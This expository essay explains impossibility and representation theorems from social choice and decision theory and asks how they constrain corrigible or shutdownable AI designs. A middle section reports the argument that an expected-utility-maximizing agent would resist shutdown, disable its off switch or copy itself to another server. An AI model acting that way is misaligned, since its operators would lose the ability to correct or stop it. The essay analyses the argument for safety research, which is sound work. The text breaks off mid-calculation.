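# How impossibility and representation theorems should and should not constrain AI safety designs

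## What the two kinds of theorem say

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no object satisfies every condition on a stated list. A representation theorem is a proof that preferences satisfying a stated list of axioms fit a certain description, usually that the agent who has them chooses as if maximizing some quantity. The best-known examples of both date from the 1940s and 1950s, when economists, mathematicians and statisticians were trying to formalize voting and choice under risk. Much later, some AI safety researchers used these theorems to argue that an AI agent that accepts correction from its operators, or one that does not maximize anything, cannot work or will not last.

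What such arguments can establish depends on the logical form of the theorems behind them. Take any conditions C₁ to Cₙ that an object x might meet, where x could be a voting rule, a set of preferences or an agent. An impossibility theorem has the form:

There is no x for which C₁(x), C₂(x), … and Cₙ(x) all hold.

Equivalently, every x fails at least one of the conditions. The proof does not show which one, or how badly it must fail. An object that violates the condition in one case out of a million may be as consistent with the theorem as one that violates it every time.

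The economist Kenneth Arrow proved the standard example of an impossibility theorem in 1951. It builds on a puzzle about majority voting that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Three voters rank the alternatives A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so the majority preference is circular and yields no ranking. Arrow asked whether any other procedure for combining rankings would do better. He required a procedure to handle any combination of individual rankings, always return a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, give no single person the power to dictate the result, and compare any two alternatives only by how people rank those two. No procedure meets all these conditions when there are at least two voters and three alternatives. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem*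 (2014), Arrow considered the conditions "value judgments" and recognized that meeting them all is sometimes not even desirable.

In physics, impossibility theorems are usually called "no-go theorems", and Dardashti (2021) observes in *No-go Theorems* that they "have stopped whole research programs". Freeborn, Gilton and Mitsch (2023), in *Haag as a How-To Theorem*, recommend changing the conditions instead. They compare the conditions of Arrow's theorem to the dials of a combination lock. The theorem shows that one combination does not open the lock, so the natural next step is to turn a dial. Their example is the US Forest Service, which in the mid-1990s had to plan land use in part of the Shoshone National Forest with an oil company, local industries and government bodies that disagreed with one another. The Forest Service went ahead with joint planning, with some success, although a quick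 reading of Arrow would suggest that no fair procedure was available. It needed only a decision that the parties would see as fair and would not challenge, which is much less demanding than meeting all of Arrow's conditions.

Freeborn and colleagues contrast Arrow's result with Bell's theorem in quantum physics, which is harder to escape because most physicists are unwilling to give up its assumptions. Bell's theorem has therefore ruled out nearly all of one class of theories. So how much a theorem constrains a designer depends on how committed the designer is to each of its conditions, which a proof cannot determine.

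A representation theorem has the form "for every x, if x meets axioms A₁ to Aₙ, then description D fits x." Proving such a theorem does not show that any particular person, firm or machine meets the axioms. The theorem can be restated as an impossibility theorem: no x can meet all the axioms without D fitting it. A designer who wants an agent that D does not fit must therefore give up at least one axiom, just as a designer of voting procedures must give up one of Arrow's conditions. An escape route is a condition that a designer gives up or weakens so that the conclusion no longer follows.

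### Indifference and preferential gaps

The representation theorems that matter most for AI concern preferences. Decision theorists define these using one relation, weak preference. An agent weakly prefers X to Y when it ranks X at least as high as Y. It strictly prefers X to Y when it weakly prefers X to Y but not Y to X, and it is indifferent between them when it weakly prefers each to the other. In *The Shutdown Problem*, a paper on designing agents that shut down on command, Thornley (2024) uses the term "preferential gap" for the remaining case, in which the agent weakly prefers neither to the other.

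Indifference and a preferential gap are both ways of having no strict preference, and they are easy to confuse. Suppose a child at an ice cream counter can have a scoop of pistachio or a scoop of lemon and strictly prefers neither. The seller now sticks a chocolate flake in the pistachio, and the child certainly likes pistachio with a flake better than pistachio without one. If the child was indifferent, the flake has to settle the matter: flaked pistachio beats plain pistachio, plain pistachio ranks level with lemon, so flaked pistachio beats lemon. If the child still has no preference, then it was never indifference. It was a gap. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the word "sweetening" for an option just like the original but certainly better in some respect that the agent cares about. Any sweetening, however small, breaks a tie between options the agent is indifferent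 between, whereas a preferential gap survives at least some of them. (A large enough improvement may still decide it. Five scoops of pistachio might do.)

Most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices, so the child can pick a flavor without preferring it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) grants that gaps disappear if preferences are nothing more than choices or dispositions to choose. But even someone who looks only at behavior could find evidence of the gap, because the child's choices follow a pattern that indifference would not produce. The child takes pistachio on some days and lemon on others, and continues to do so when the pistachio comes with a flake, but never takes plain pistachio when flaked pistachio is available for the same price.

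### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

The most cited representation theorem comes from *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. Its four axioms concern preferences over lotteries. A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes, such as a one-in-four chance of a trip to Amsterdam and a three-in-four chance of a trip to Cardiff. An outcome that is sure to happen counts as a lottery that gives it probability 1.

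- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent weakly prefers one to the other. This axiom forbids preferential gaps.
- Transitivity: if the agent weakly prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it weakly prefers X to Z.
- Independence: if the agent strictly prefers X to Y, then mixing both with the same third lottery Z, in the same proportion, does not disturb the preference. For any probability p above zero, the agent strictly prefers "X with probability p, otherwise Z" to "Y with probability p, otherwise Z".
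- Continuity: if the agent ranks B between A and C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good, for the agent, as getting B for sure.

Now let u be a function that assigns a number, a utility, to each outcome. If lottery L gives outcomes O₁, …, Oₙ with probabilities p₁, …, pₙ, its expected utility is

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ).

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a function u such that the agent weakly prefers one lottery to another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high. The only functions that work are u and those of the form a·u + b, where a is positive and b is any number, so only the zero point and unit are arbitrary, as with temperature scales.

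An example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry illustrates where the numbers come from. A traveler ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and of Cardiff at 1. By continuity, some lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam is as good as Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4. Now suppose the traveler has an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. By independence (with help from continuity), we can replace Bangkok with the equally good lottery, which leaves a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The expected utility is also ½ · ¾ + ½ · 0 = 3/8. Every lottery over the three cities reduces in this way to some chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, and the traveler prefers the larger chance of Cardiff.

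The description breaks down when an axiom fails. Suppose we assign utilities to the child's ice creams. If pistachio and lemon get different numbers, the child must strictly prefer one of them, which is false. If they get the same number, flaked pistachio gets a higher number than lemon, so the child must strictly prefer it to lemon, which is also false. A single preferential gap is therefore enough to keep an agent from counting as an expected-utility maximizer over those options.

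Independence is the axiom that people most famously violate. The economist Maurice Allais described the problem in 1953. In one version, people choose between $2,400 for sure and a lottery with a hundred tickets, of which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. Many people choose the sure $2,400. The same people then choose a 33% chance of $2,500 over a 34% chance of $2,400, with nothing otherwise in either case. The first choice implies that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second implies that it is smaller. No function u can satisfy both, but many people who see the conflict do not feel that they have made a mistake.

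Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as given. The statistician Leonard Savage dropped that assumption in 1954. He started with six axioms on preferences among acts, whose outcomes depend on which state of the world is actual. From these he derived both a utility function and a unique probability function that can be read as the agent's beliefs.

### Theorem, norm and prediction

Discussions of AI often conflate a theorem, a norm, and a prediction. The theorem is that preferences that satisfy the axioms have an expected-utility representation. The norm is that rational agents satisfy the axioms, and the prediction is that advanced AI systems will satisfy them.

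The theorem is well established. *Von Neumann Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2026) formally proves that the axioms are necessary and sufficient, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) gives another formal proof in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step.

The norm of maximizing expected utility needs its own argument. Meacham and Weisberg (2011) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that representation theorems cannot justify it by themselves. Gustafsson accepts the axioms as requirements of rationality and defends them one at a time with money pumps, which are series of choices that leave an agent with something worse than it could have kept. He concedes that the argument for continuity is only "almost" of that kind. Completeness requires a rational person to be able to compare any two options, such as a policy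 that teaches two more people to read and one that helps two more people live to sixty. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many instead hold that rationality constrains the judgments a person has without requiring a judgment about every pair. Most decision theorists ask only that one could fill in the missing preferences without breaking the other requirements.

Even if the norm is correct and rational agents satisfy the axioms, it doesn't follow that advanced AI systems will satisfy them. That prediction needs a further premise about how such systems come to be, for example that training removes violations because violations hurt performance. The prediction could also come true without the norm, if ordinary training produced agents with complete preferences whether or not rationality requires them. An engineer may also have good reason to build an agent that violates a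 norm of rationality. Thornley proposes the name "constructive decision theory" for the study of how we want artificial agents to behave and how we can create agents that behave that way, as distinct from the study of how actual agents behave or how rational ones would.

### Corrigible and shutdownable agents

The safety designs at issue are mostly attempts to build agents that do not resist their operators. The standard term comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists many forms of outside correction, and they set out four requirements as a minimum:

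1. The agent at least tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
2. It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
3. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, it tends to fix it, or at the very least tells the programmers.
4. It preserves their ability to correct it or shut it down, even as it modifies itself or creates new agents, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

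Thornley uses the narrower term "shutdownable" for agents that shut down when we want them to. MuZero, a game-playing system from Google DeepMind, is trivially shutdownable because it has no information that it can be turned off and no way to prevent it. Shutdownability is harder to ensure in agents that could disable an off switch or copy themselves to another server, because whether they shut down depends partly on what they want. A shutdownable agent might still mislead its programmers or resist changes to its goals while it is running, so it need not be corrigible.

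The argument that such designs are unstable adds a step to the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. Soares and colleagues, who use "rational agents" to mean expected-utility maximizers, argue that an agent maximizing almost any utility function has an incentive to prevent its own shutdown, because it can attain more utility if it keeps operating. This does not follow from the theorem alone, which doesn't restrict which outcomes have high utility. An agent that assigns the same utility to every outcome satisfies all four axioms and has no reason to prevent its shutdown, but it is useless because it has no reason to do anything else either. Thornley therefore asks for agents that are both shutdownable and useful, arguing that developers who cannot have both may choose useful agents that are not shutdownable.

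Thornley's theorems concern agents that can influence whether someone presses their shutdown button. A designer can look for a way around them by asking, for each condition, whether it is feasible to train a useful agent that violates it and whether violating it would help keep the agent shutdownable. At first look, Thornley found no condition for which both answers were clearly yes. When a theorem appears to rule out some other kind of safety design, the designer can similarly ask which of its conditions could be given up and what would be lost by doing so.

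## Restricting the domain: median votes and payments

Economists have long given up one condition of a theorem to save the rest, often in mechanism design. A mechanism is a rule, such as an election, an auction or a formula for sharing the cost of a road, that turns people's reports or actions into a collective outcome. The designer usually doesn't know what the participants want and has to ask them, and they may gain by lying. *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Mechanisms* (Levin, 2009) gives the example of a bank that overstates its need for a bailout so that taxpayers absorb its losses. A mechanism is strategy-proof if no one can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

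Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first places wins, is not strategy-proof. Suppose nine voters have these preferences:

- Four voters rank A first, B second and C third.
- Three voters rank B, C, A.
- Two voters rank C, B, A.

If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four first places, and the two voters who favor C get the option they like least. If both put B first instead, B wins by five votes to four. Strategy-proofness concerns what one voter can do alone, but plurality voting fails that test too. After one of the two switches, A and B have four votes each. If ties go to B, that voter has already gained. If ties go to A, the other voter can now change the winner alone.

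Other voting rules have the same weakness. In the Borda count with three options, a first place is worth two points and a second place one. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Mehlhorn, Cembrano and Shahkarami, 2025) gives an example in which nine people choose a meal. Two rank salad, pizza, burger; four rank burger, pizza, salad; and three rank pizza, burger, salad. Honest ballots give pizza 12 points, burger 11 and salad 4. If the four who rank burger first falsely put pizza last, pizza drops to 8 and burger wins with 11.

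### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite independently proved that no voting rule can fix this without a serious sacrifice. Gibbard published the result in 1973 and Satterthwaite in 1975. Arrow's theorem is about procedures that return a whole ranking, whereas this one is about rules that only have to pick a winner. No such rule meets all four of these conditions:

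1. At least three options can win, each for some combination of ballots.
2. Voters may have any preference order over the options.
3. The rule is strategy-proof.
4. There is no dictator, meaning a voter whose favorite among the possible winners always wins.

Without the first condition, a majority vote between two options would satisfy the rest, because voting for the option you like less can only help it win. Without the fourth, we could appoint a dictator, who has no reason to lie, and ignore everyone else's ballots. Plurality voting and the Borda count violate the third. The second condition specifies the domain, the set of preferences over which the other conditions must hold.

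The theorem also assumes that chance plays no part, so drawing lots to decide whose favorite wins ("random dictatorship") avoids its conclusion. More elaborate ballots don't, because Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved the result for any procedure in which people choose actions and the actions determine an outcome. To see why, suppose a procedure gave each person a strategy that was best whatever the others did. A clerk could then ask people for their preferences and play those strategies for them. Nobody would have a reason to lie to the clerk, so this arrangement would be a strategy-proof voting rule, and the theorem would apply to it.

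Demuynck (2026), in *Lecture 2*, sets out a short proof by Arunava Sen. It starts with two voters and a rule under which an option wins whenever both put it first. If x wins and a voter then changes her ballot without lifting anything from below x to above it, x must still win. Suppose y won instead. If she ranked y above x on the old ballot, she could have gained by lying with the new one. If she ranked y below x, she still does on the new ballot, so when the new ballot is the honest one she can gain by handing in the old one. It follows that an option can't win if both voters prefer some other option to it. (Otherwise let both move the better option to the top. The loser of that comparison would still have to win, although both voters now put the other option first.)

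Now suppose voter 1 likes a best, voter 2 likes b best, and c wins. If voter 1 moves b up to second place, the winner must be b or c, because only b has moved and any other winner would give her a reason to submit one of her two ballots when the other is her true ranking. Both voters now rank b above c, so b wins. It still wins if voter 2 then moves a up to second place. But if voter 2 makes his change first and voter 1 makes hers second, the same reasoning shows that a wins. Both orders end with the same two ballots, which can't produce two different winners, so the winner must always be one of the two voters' favorites.

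It remains to show that the same voter gets their way every time. Suppose voter 1 wins when her favorite is a and voter 2's is b. If she then moves c to the top of her ballot, the winner can only be a or c, since nothing else moved. The winner must also be one of the two favorites, now c and b, so c wins. Similar steps lead from "c against b" to "c against a" and then to "b against a", and voter 1 wins each time, which makes her a dictator. This argument works only with a third option. With only two options, the rule "a wins unless both voters want b" is strategy-proof and has no dictator, because voter 1 wins one kind of disagreement and voter 2 the other. For larger electorates, the proof treats two voters as a pair who hand in identical ballots and adds voters one at a time.

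### Single-peaked preferences and the median

The proof depends on rearranging ballots freely, but in some situations nobody has the preferences that the rearranged ballots would express. In 1948 the economist Duncan Black studied committees whose options lie along a line, such as candidates from left to right or amounts to spend. *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences* (Weymark, 2011) defines a person's preferences as single-peaked if there is one best point, the peak, and on either side of it the person prefers a point nearer the peak to one farther out. The definition does not restrict how the person compares points on opposite sides of the peak.

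Black found that with an odd number of voters with single-peaked preferences, the median peak beats every other option in a majority vote, and that choosing it is strategy-proof. For example, three villages at kilometers 2, 5 and 9 of a 20-kilometer road have to agree on a site for a clinic, and each wants it as close as possible. If all three report honestly, the median is kilometer 5.

- The village at 5 gets its favorite site and has nothing to gain.
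- The village at 2 would like to pull the clinic toward itself. Any report up to 5 leaves the median at 5, though. A report of 7 moves it to 7, and a report above 9 moves it to 9, both of which are farther away.
- The village at 9 changes nothing with any report of 5 or more. A report of 3 moves the clinic to 3, and a report below 2 moves it to 2.

Averaging the reports would not work. Honest reports average 5⅓, but the village at 9 can move the clinic to its own location by reporting 20, since (2 + 5 + 20)/3 = 9.

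The nine voters in the plurality example also have single-peaked preferences if we place the options on a line in the order A, B, C. Four peaks are at A, three at B and two at C, so the median, the fifth peak, is at B. B beats A by five to four and C by seven to two, and the two supporters of C no longer gain by lying. Of the six ways to rank three options, single-peakedness excludes only ACB and CAB, which put the middle option last. Excluding them rules out Condorcet's cycle, which needs a voter with the order CAB, and blocks the proof of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. When the favorites are A and C, the proof has voter 1 lift C to second place, which gives the ballot ACB, and no voter in this domain would honestly cast that ballot.

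Other rules besides the median also work here. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, characterized all rules that are strategy-proof, treat voters alike, and never choose a point when everyone would prefer another. With n voters, each of these rules takes the median of the n peaks and n − 1 fixed ballots that the designer sets in advance. For the three villages, fixed ballots at 0 and 20 cancel out and leave the clinic at 5. Two ballots at 0 move it to 2, the smallest peak. Two ballots at 6 move it to 6, which the designer might choose if the region already owns land there. Moulin assumed that voters report only their peaks, but Weymark shows that efficient strategy-proof rules on this domain depend only on the peaks anyway.

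### Payments

In many decisions, the options have no natural order along a line. If the participants can pay and receive money, a designer can instead assume that preferences are quasi-linear, meaning that each person's utility is the outcome's value to them, in money, minus what they pay. Under this assumption, a person who values an outcome at $10 would do so whether rich or poor, and doesn't care what the others pay.

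On this domain, the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, which has its name from three economists, is strategy-proof and always selects the outcome with the highest total value. Each person i reports a value vᵢ(x) for every possible outcome x. The mechanism selects the outcome x* for which the sum of the reported values is highest, and person i pays

pᵢ = maxₓ Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*).

The first term is the highest total value the others could have had if i were absent. The second is the total value they get now. Each person therefore pays for the loss their presence causes everyone else.

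Suppose three bidders value a painting at 10, 7 and 4, and the first bidder gets it. Without that bidder, the others could have had a total value of 7, and now they have 0, so the price is 7. Each loser pays nothing, since their presence doesn't change who gets the painting. The winner would still pay 7 after bidding 8, but a bid of 6 would lose the painting and forgo a gain of 3. The second bidder could win by bidding 11, but would then pay 10 for something worth 7 to them.

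Honesty is best in general because person i ends up with vᵢ(x*) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ vⱼ(x*) minus the first term of the formula. Person i can't influence that first term, since it depends only on other people's reports. The rest is the total value to everybody, which the mechanism maximizes if i tells the truth. The same argument holds if we replace the first term with any other amount that doesn't depend on i's report. The resulting mechanisms are called Groves mechanisms.

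In an auction, the seller keeps the payments, but a group deciding something for itself has no seller. Suppose three neighbors are considering paving a shared lane. After their shares of the cost, paving would be worth $600 to the first, −$200 to the second and −$100 to the third. The total is $300, so they should pave. The first neighbor pays $300, the combined loss of the other two, who would not have paved the lane on their own and pay nothing. The $300 then has to leave the group, because returning it can reward a false report. If the neighbors split it equally, each gets $100, and the second neighbor can do better by reporting −$300 instead of −$200. They still pave the lane, but the first neighbor's payment rises to $400 and each neighbor gets about $133.

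The payments can also go the other way. *On the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods* (Green and Laffont, 1977) analyzes a version in which each person receives the sum of the other people's reported values if the project goes ahead. For the lane, these payments are −$300, $500 and $400. Each neighbor then ends up with $300, the project's total value, so all three want the outcome with the highest total. But someone has to supply the net subsidy of $600. With n people, that subsidy is n − 1 times the project's total value.

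Changing the formula doesn't help, because Laffont and Green (1977), in *Characterization of Satisfactory Mechanisms for the Revelation of Preferences for Public Goods*, proved that Groves mechanisms are the only ones that make honesty a dominant strategy and always select the outcome with the highest total value. Moreno and Moscoso (2010), in *Strategy-Proof Allocation Mechanisms for Economies with Public Goods*, point out that because the budgets of Groves mechanisms do not balance, strategy-proofness is incompatible with full efficiency, which also requires that no money go to waste. Walker (1980), in *On the Nonexistence of a Dominant Strategy Mechanism*, showed that the outcomes of a strategy-proof mechanism fall short of full efficiency "virtually everywhere". Narrowing the domain further doesn't easily help, because Holmstrom (1979) proved that Groves mechanisms remain the only candidates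 on any convex domain, one that contains every blend of any two valuations in it.

So payments avoid one impossibility theorem but run into another, and the designer again has to choose what to give up. One option is to require only that honesty be best for people on average, given their beliefs about one another, which allows Bayesian mechanisms. Green and Laffont suggest giving up some accuracy instead. The government would apply the procedure to a random sample and accept that the result may be wrong for the whole population. Subsidies grow with the square of the sample size, so the best sample is small. Its size grows no faster than the cube root of the population, and in one of their simulations it was 238 people out of a million. Moulin (2007), in *Strategy-proof assignment with a vanishing budget surplus*, looks for VCG mechanisms that assign identical objects and leave very little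 money over.

Strategy-proofness also protects only against people who lie alone. Green and Laffont note that under the subsidy scheme, any two people can enrich each other by both announcing enormous values. They add that honesty matters less to each person as the population grows, because a single report is less likely to change the decision. *Thirteen Reasons Why the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves Process Is Not Practical* argues that research has limited practical value if it insists on keeping honesty a dominant strategy while compromising on the other practical problems. That seems too harsh for the sale of one painting to bidders who don't know each other, but it is hard to dismiss for a public project with thousands of beneficiaries.

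### When the restriction is false

Suppose the people at kilometer 9 in the road example don't always prefer a closer clinic. Their first choice is still to have it near them, but their second is kilometer 3, where many of their relatives live, and they like kilometer 5 least of the three. They can now gain by reporting 3. The other two villages still have no reason to lie, because the argument for each of them used only its own preferences. Only one report becomes unreliable, but it may well decide where the clinic goes.

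*Partial Single-Peakedness* discusses simulations from 1969 by the political scientist Richard Niemi, in which voters ranked three options. The larger the share of voters with single-peaked preferences, the more likely the majority preference was to yield a ranking without cycles. A restriction that is roughly true can therefore still help avoid majority cycles, but it doesn't guarantee that nobody will gain by lying.

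Adding a second dimension causes a more serious problem, because a voter can gain by misreporting. Suppose three council members set the budgets for roads and schools, in millions, by taking the median on each issue separately. The first member wants 5 for each and cares most that the total is 10. The second wants 8 for roads and 1 for schools, and the third wants 9 for each. Honest reports give 8 for roads and 5 for schools, a total of 13. If the first member instead asks for 2 for schools, the result is 8 and 2, a total of 10, which that member prefers. This member's preferences are single-peaked on each issue when the other is held fixed, but the member's best amount for schools depends on what the council spends on roads.

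When the issues don't interact in this way, preferences are separable and taking the median on each issue remains strategy-proof. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) describes the strategy-proof rules for this case. Without separability, dictatorship becomes a problem again. Moreno and Moscoso cite a theorem that Lin Zhou proved in 1991 for decisions about public goods. If people may have any continuous preferences for which a blend of two options is never worse than both of them, then any strategy-proof mechanism whose possible outcomes vary in at least two dimensions is dictatorial. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) recovers part of Black's result by requiring a larger majority for change. Under certain conditions on how preferences are distributed, no alternative can win 64% of the vote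 against the mean voter's favorite. That outcome is stable, but computing the mean from people's own reports still isn't safe, because people can shift an average toward their favorite by exaggerating.

Quasi-linearity fails when bidders are short of cash. Suppose two identical paintings are for sale. One bidder values each at 10 but has only 8 to spend. Two others want one painting each and value it at 7 and 4. If everyone bids honestly, the first bidder wins both paintings and owes 7 + 4 = 11, which is more than they have. If they pretend to want only one, they get it for 4, the value lost by the bidder who is displaced. The other painting then goes to someone who values it at 7 instead of 10, so the mechanism is no longer strategy-proof or efficient.

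A domain restriction is not suspect in itself. As Barberà, Berga and Moreno (2021) observe in *Restricted environments and incentive compatibility in interdependent values models*, a mechanism can have an attractive list of properties only if its designer limits the class of problems somewhat. But the restriction has to hold in the cases where the mechanism will be used, and someone has to be able to check that it does. The reports are little help with this, because a council member who asks for 2 for schools in order to stay on budget looks just like one who really wants 2. Accepting only single-peaked ballots doesn't help either, because it limits what people can write down without changing what they want.

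The evidence has to come from elsewhere. A seller can demand a bank guarantee before the auction, and a regional planner can ask whether the villages want the building nearby at all. According to *Strategy-proofness with single-peaked and single-dipped preferences* (2023), single-peaked preferences are a natural assumption for a school or a hospital. For a landfill, people are more likely to have a single worst site and to prefer sites farther from it, so the planner would need a different rule, such as a majority vote between the two ends of the road.

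Designers of AI agents can also restrict the domain by assuming that an agent will only face certain situations, such as ones where it can't affect its own shutdown. Engineers can confirm this for the game-playing system MuZero by looking at its inputs and possible moves. It would be much harder to check that an agent with access to a company's servers will never come across a way to disable its off switch.

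## Randomizing the outcome

A designer who can't restrict what people want can still avoid the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem by letting a rule return a lottery over the options, with probabilities that depend on the ballots. The simplest such rule picks one ballot at random and declares its first choice the winner. Nobody gains by lying, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then its owner wants it to name their real favorite. No voter is sure to get their way. *Strategyproof Randomized Social Choice for Restricted Sets of Utility Functions* (Lederer, 2025) calls randomization a "natural escape route" from the theorem, but it helps only to a limited extent.

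### Gibbard's theorem for rules that use chance

A voter's ranking of the options doesn't determine which of two lotteries they prefer. Gibbard's *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance* (1977) therefore assumes that voters maximize expected utility. It counts a rule as strategy-proof only if no voter can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever utilities underlie their ranking.

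Drawing a ballot at random passes this test. So does drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them, since lying about that pair can only help the option the voter likes less. Tossing a coin to choose between these procedures also passes. Gibbard proved that every strategy-proof rule is a probability mixture of rules, each of which either depends on only one particular voter's ballot or can elect only two particular options.

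People usually cite a narrower form of the theorem, as *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences under Conditional Expected Utility* (Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan, 2026) does. This form adds unanimity, the condition that an option everyone ranks first must win for certain. If there are at least three options, unanimity excludes from the mixture every rule that can elect only two of them, because such a rule fails when everyone's favorite is a third option. A rule that depends only on voter i's ballot must elect i's favorite, because it must do so when everyone else agrees with i, and the other ballots don't affect it.

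When all preferences are allowed, any strategy-proof rule that respects unanimity is a random dictatorship. One voter is drawn, with a fixed probability pᵢ for each voter i, and that voter's favorite wins. If the rule treats all n voters alike, each has probability 1/n, as in the draw from the hat.

Random dictatorship can give every voter a lower expected utility than a compromise would. Suppose voter 1 ranks the options X, Y, Z and voter 2 ranks them Z, Y, X. Each assigns utility 1 to their favorite, 0.9 to Y and 0 to the option they like least. If each voter is equally likely to be drawn, each has an expected utility of ½ · 1 + ½ · 0 = 0.5. Choosing Y would give both of them 0.9, but Y never wins because it is nobody's favorite. Even if voter 1 had an 80% chance of being drawn, the expected utilities would be 0.8 and 0.2, and both voters would still prefer Y.

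Gibbard used a compromise of this kind to prove that only an ordinary dictatorship remains if we also forbid every lottery to which all the voters prefer some other lottery. For any p strictly between 0 and 1, voter 1 could value Y at more than p and voter 2 could value it at more than 1 − p. Both would then prefer Y to the lottery that random dictatorship gives them, so random dictatorship sometimes returns a forbidden lottery.

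Random dictatorship also gives a tiny minority a chance to impose an option that nearly everyone else ranks last. If 99 of 100 voters rank Z last and one ranks it first, Z wins one time in a hundred. Lederer cites a 2002 theorem by Benoît which implies that every rule that is strategy-proof in Gibbard's sense has some chance of electing an option that all but one voter rank last.

### What counts as a gain

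Gibbard's definition of strategy-proofness is strict. Suppose a third voter joins, who ranks the options Y, X, Z, and the group uses the Condorcet rule. This rule elects the option that beats every other in a majority vote, if there is one, and otherwise gives all options an equal chance. Here Y beats both X and Z by two to one, so Y wins. If voter 1 falsely reports X, Z, Y, the majorities form a cycle and each option has a one-third chance. If u is voter 1's utility for Y, the lie changes their expected utility from u to (1 + u)/3, which is an improvement only if u is below ½. At u = 0.9, voter 1 would lose by lying, but the rule still isn't strategy-proof by Gibbard's definition, because another voter with the same ranking would gain if their u were below ½.

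Brandt and Lederer (2024), in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice*, count a lie as successful only if it raises expected utility for every utility function that fits the ranking. The Condorcet rule is strategy-proof by this weaker standard, and so are many others, including rules that come arbitrarily close to electing the option with the most first places. But Brandt and Lederer also found new impossibilities. One concerns rules that always choose from some set of options with equal chances. No such rule can be strategy-proof, even by the weaker standard, if it always elects an option that beats all others by majority and never gives a chance to an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it.

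A designer could instead restrict the utilities voters may have. Lederer studies a rule that elects an option for certain if all but k voters rank it first, and otherwise draws a ballot at random. With k = 1 and the same three voters, honest ballots give each option a one-third chance, but voter 1 can make Y win for certain by putting it first. This time, voter 1 gains by lying if u is above ½. Lederer shows that nobody gains by lying if every voter's utility gap between their first and second choices is at least k times the gap between their second and last. But this condition excludes voters who would be happy with a compromise. Suppose voters may value their second choice at 0.99 and their third at 0. Then no rule that avoids unanimously worse options can guarantee an option a probability more than about 0.02 above the share of voters who rank it first, which is its probability under random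 dictatorship.

Asking voters for their utilities directly doesn't help either, according to a theorem that Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 and that Börgers and Smith (2014) discuss in *Robust mechanism design and dominant strategy voting rules*. Suppose honesty must be best for every utility function and whatever the others report, a unanimous favorite must win, and an option that everyone ranks last must have no chance. With three or more options, only random dictatorships qualify, so the rule has to ignore how much voters like Y. *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) also proves that no extension of random dictatorship to ballots that allow ties is both efficient and strategy-proof.

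Börgers and Smith do find a way to reach the compromise. Each voter submits a ranking and a list of acceptable options. If any option is on everyone's list, the drawn voter must choose from the options that everyone accepts. Otherwise, the rule is ordinary random dictatorship. In the two-voter example, both can list Y along with their favorite, and Y wins. But voter 1's best strategy now depends on what voter 1 expects of voter 2. If voter 2's favorite is Y and voter 2 accepts nothing else, voter 1 gets 0.9 by accepting Y and ½ · 1 + ½ · 0.9 = 0.95 by refusing it. The rule avoids random dictatorship by giving up the requirement that each voter have a strategy that is best whatever the others do.

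### A facility on a line

Randomizing can achieve more when the domain is narrower. For people who live along a road, the median location also minimizes the total distance to a facility. The designer of an ambulance station may care more about the person who lives farthest away. The best site is then the midpoint between the leftmost and rightmost residents, but residents can pull the midpoint toward themselves by exaggerating, as they can with the average. If the residents are at 0 and 1, the resident at 1 can move the midpoint from ½ to 1 by reporting 2.

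Procaccia and Tennenholtz (2013), in *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money*, asked how close a strategy-proof rule can come to the optimum. They took the greatest distance from any resident to the site a rule picks, divided it by the greatest distance under the best possible site, and looked for the rule with the lowest worst-case ratio. Always building at the leftmost resident's location is strategy-proof. For residents at 0 and 1, it makes the greatest distance 1, compared with ½ at the midpoint, so the ratio is 2.

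No deterministic strategy-proof rule has a ratio below 2. Suppose one did, and it chose a point c, at ½ or to the right of it, when the residents were at 0 and 1. (If c is to the left, the mirror image of the argument applies.) Then suppose the residents' true locations are 0 and c. To keep the ratio below 2, the rule would have to place the facility strictly between them. But then the resident at c could report 1 and move the facility to c.

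The randomized rule picks the leftmost location with probability ¼, the rightmost with probability ¼ and the midpoint with probability ½. For residents at 0 and 1, the greatest distance is 1 if the facility goes to either end and ½ if it goes to the middle. Its expected value is

¼ · 1 + ¼ · 1 + ½ · ½ = ¾,

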